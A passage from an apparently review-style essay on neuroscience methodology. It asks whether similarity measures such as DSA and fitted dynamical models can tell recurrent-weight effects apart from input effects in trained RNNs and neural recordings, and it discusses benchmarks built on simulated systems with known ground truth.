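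Schuessler and colleagues found a milder version of the contrast in recordings from monkeys. The correlation between activity and decoder was 0.04 to 0.07 during a cycling movement, and 0.17 to 0.23 when the animals controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface. The data sets differ in other ways, such as whether the researchers averaged over trials. But a difference is expected, because experimenters usually choose a decoder for the interface that reads the largest patterns of activity. Results from these interfaces may therefore overstate how closely neural activity follows the output in ordinary movement.

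### The task as a third cause

If networks with different weights follow similar paths, something else must explain the similarity. The obvious candidate is the task, which supplies the inputs and determines which weights count as a success in training. The task can help explain the similarity even though it isn't an extra term in the update rule.

Fakharian, Ghalambor and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effect of Input and Task-optimization on the Dynamics of RNNs*, tried to separate the task's two effects. They trained three types of network on four tasks with the same timing, using five sets of starting weights for each pairing of network type and task. The tasks were choosing between signals according to context, responding or withholding a response, comparing two stimuli across a delay, and weighing uncertain evidence.

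One analysis compared trained and untrained networks given the same task inputs. Another compared trained networks given either task inputs or random noise. Both used DSA to measure the distances between networks in each phase of the task, then tested how easily a simple classifier could distinguish between tasks, between trained and untrained networks, or between task inputs and noise. The results varied considerably with the type of network and the pair of tasks, but a combined analysis of all the results suggested that input structure was the main influence.

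This is a short conference abstract, and its method is probably biased towards that conclusion. DSA doesn't account for inputs, so a change in input can look like a change in dynamics, as with the copying units described earlier. Even a network with no recurrence could therefore seem to have different dynamics when given task inputs than when given random noise.

Comparing trained and untrained networks on the same inputs avoids this problem, so it is a fairer test of what training adds. Huang and colleagues' result on harder tasks needs a similar control. Their networks shared a task, so they received the same kind of input, and adding input channels to each network might make the dynamics look more alike even without training. Running untrained networks on the same inputs would show how much of the similarity arises this way.

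The word "task" can also be ambiguous, because a task has both inputs and a goal. Fakharian and colleagues conclude that task structure matters more than training the connectivity, but by task structure they mean the inputs. Two tasks can have the same inputs and different goals. For example, one network could add up a series of pulses while another reports the latest pulse. If two groups of networks trained this way differed systematically, the inputs couldn't explain the difference. It would have to come from the goal, through the weights that training produced.

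### Testing a method on a known system

The problem with DSA is easy to see in a copying unit because we know how the unit works. Jonas and Kording likewise recommended testing a method on a known system before trusting it on an unknown one. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) compares their idea with the common practice of trying new methods on standard or artificial data sets with known properties. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) checks methods that infer causes from recordings against experiments on Jonas and Kording's chip, in which transistors were disturbed to find out which others they affected.

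In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) tested models that reconstruct neural activity from a few hidden variables. They simulated a chaotic system with three variables, converted its path into the firing rates of artificial neurons, and generated random spikes from those rates. They then fitted two kinds of model to the spikes, one using a standard recurrent network and the other using a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network calculates the rate of change of the state.

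Each model was scored in two ways. Rate R² measures how well the model recovers the true firing rates, and state R² measures how much of the variation in its hidden state the true variables can account for. A model can have a high rate R² and a low state R² if it reproduces the activity but adds dynamics that the real system doesn't have.

The recurrent models needed ten dimensions to recover the firing rates as well as the differential equation model did with three. Their best state R², which compares a model's internal state with the true variables, was 0.69 with 50 dimensions, while the three-dimensional differential equation model reached 0.94. In real recordings the true variables are unknown, so nobody can calculate the state R². A good fit to the activity would then be the only evidence available, and in this case it would have hidden the recurrent models' error.

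These simulated systems had no external inputs, so a method could pass the test without being able to distinguish input-driven dynamics from autonomous ones. The systems also performed no task, unlike the brain circuits researchers want to understand.

The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark (2025), which evaluates models of neural dynamics, includes networks that have learned a task. A researcher can record one of these networks as if it were a brain, fit a model to the recordings, and compare the model's dynamics with the network's.

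*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), a Princeton thesis, tested the benchmark's scores on models of the click-counting task. Rate R² was robust across models, but state R² was reliable only for models with few dimensions. Some models also fitted the recorded activity without reproducing how quickly the original network's activity faded. This failure is serious for the question of weights and inputs, because those timescales show how long the effect of past states lasts.

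A method can also recover the right dynamics but lead to the wrong explanation for them. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted recordings with a model that generates a new set of recurrent weights for each trial but has no term for external input. They tested it on a simulated network of 200 units driven by sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz. As the input frequency rose, the eigenvalues of the fitted weights changed to produce faster rotation, even though the simulated network's recurrent weights were fixed.

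Jamkhandi and colleagues present this as success in recovering the network's dynamics. The fitted weights do describe how the activity moved on each trial, but the network's real recurrent weights never changed. The fitted model could represent a faster input only by changing its weights, so a difference in input appeared as a difference in weights. The same thing would happen with recordings from an animal, where no one could check the fitted weights against the real ones.

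A benchmark for this question therefore has to vary the weights and the inputs separately. The test of InputDSA described earlier partly did this, varying the input weights but not the input signals. By contrast, *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) tested similarity measures on simulated attractors and on networks as they learned. A good result there supports using DSA to compare dynamics, but it doesn't show that DSA can identify whether a difference comes from the weights or the inputs.

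The test systems also have to be difficult enough. In *CausalDynamics*, a large benchmark for methods that infer causal structure from time series, Herdeanu, Nathaniel and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier benchmarks used systems with few variables, no randomness and only weak nonlinearity. Success on those systems is weak evidence that a method will work on a noisy network with hundreds of units.

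Trained networks have another weakness as test systems: researchers know their weights but not necessarily how they work. The designers of the MOS 6502, by contrast, could say what every part of the chip was for. Jamkhandi and colleagues also tested their model on a network that had learned a memory task, and found fixed points similar to those Driscoll and colleagues had described in networks trained on that task. But the fixed points used for comparison came from another numerical search, which can miss some.
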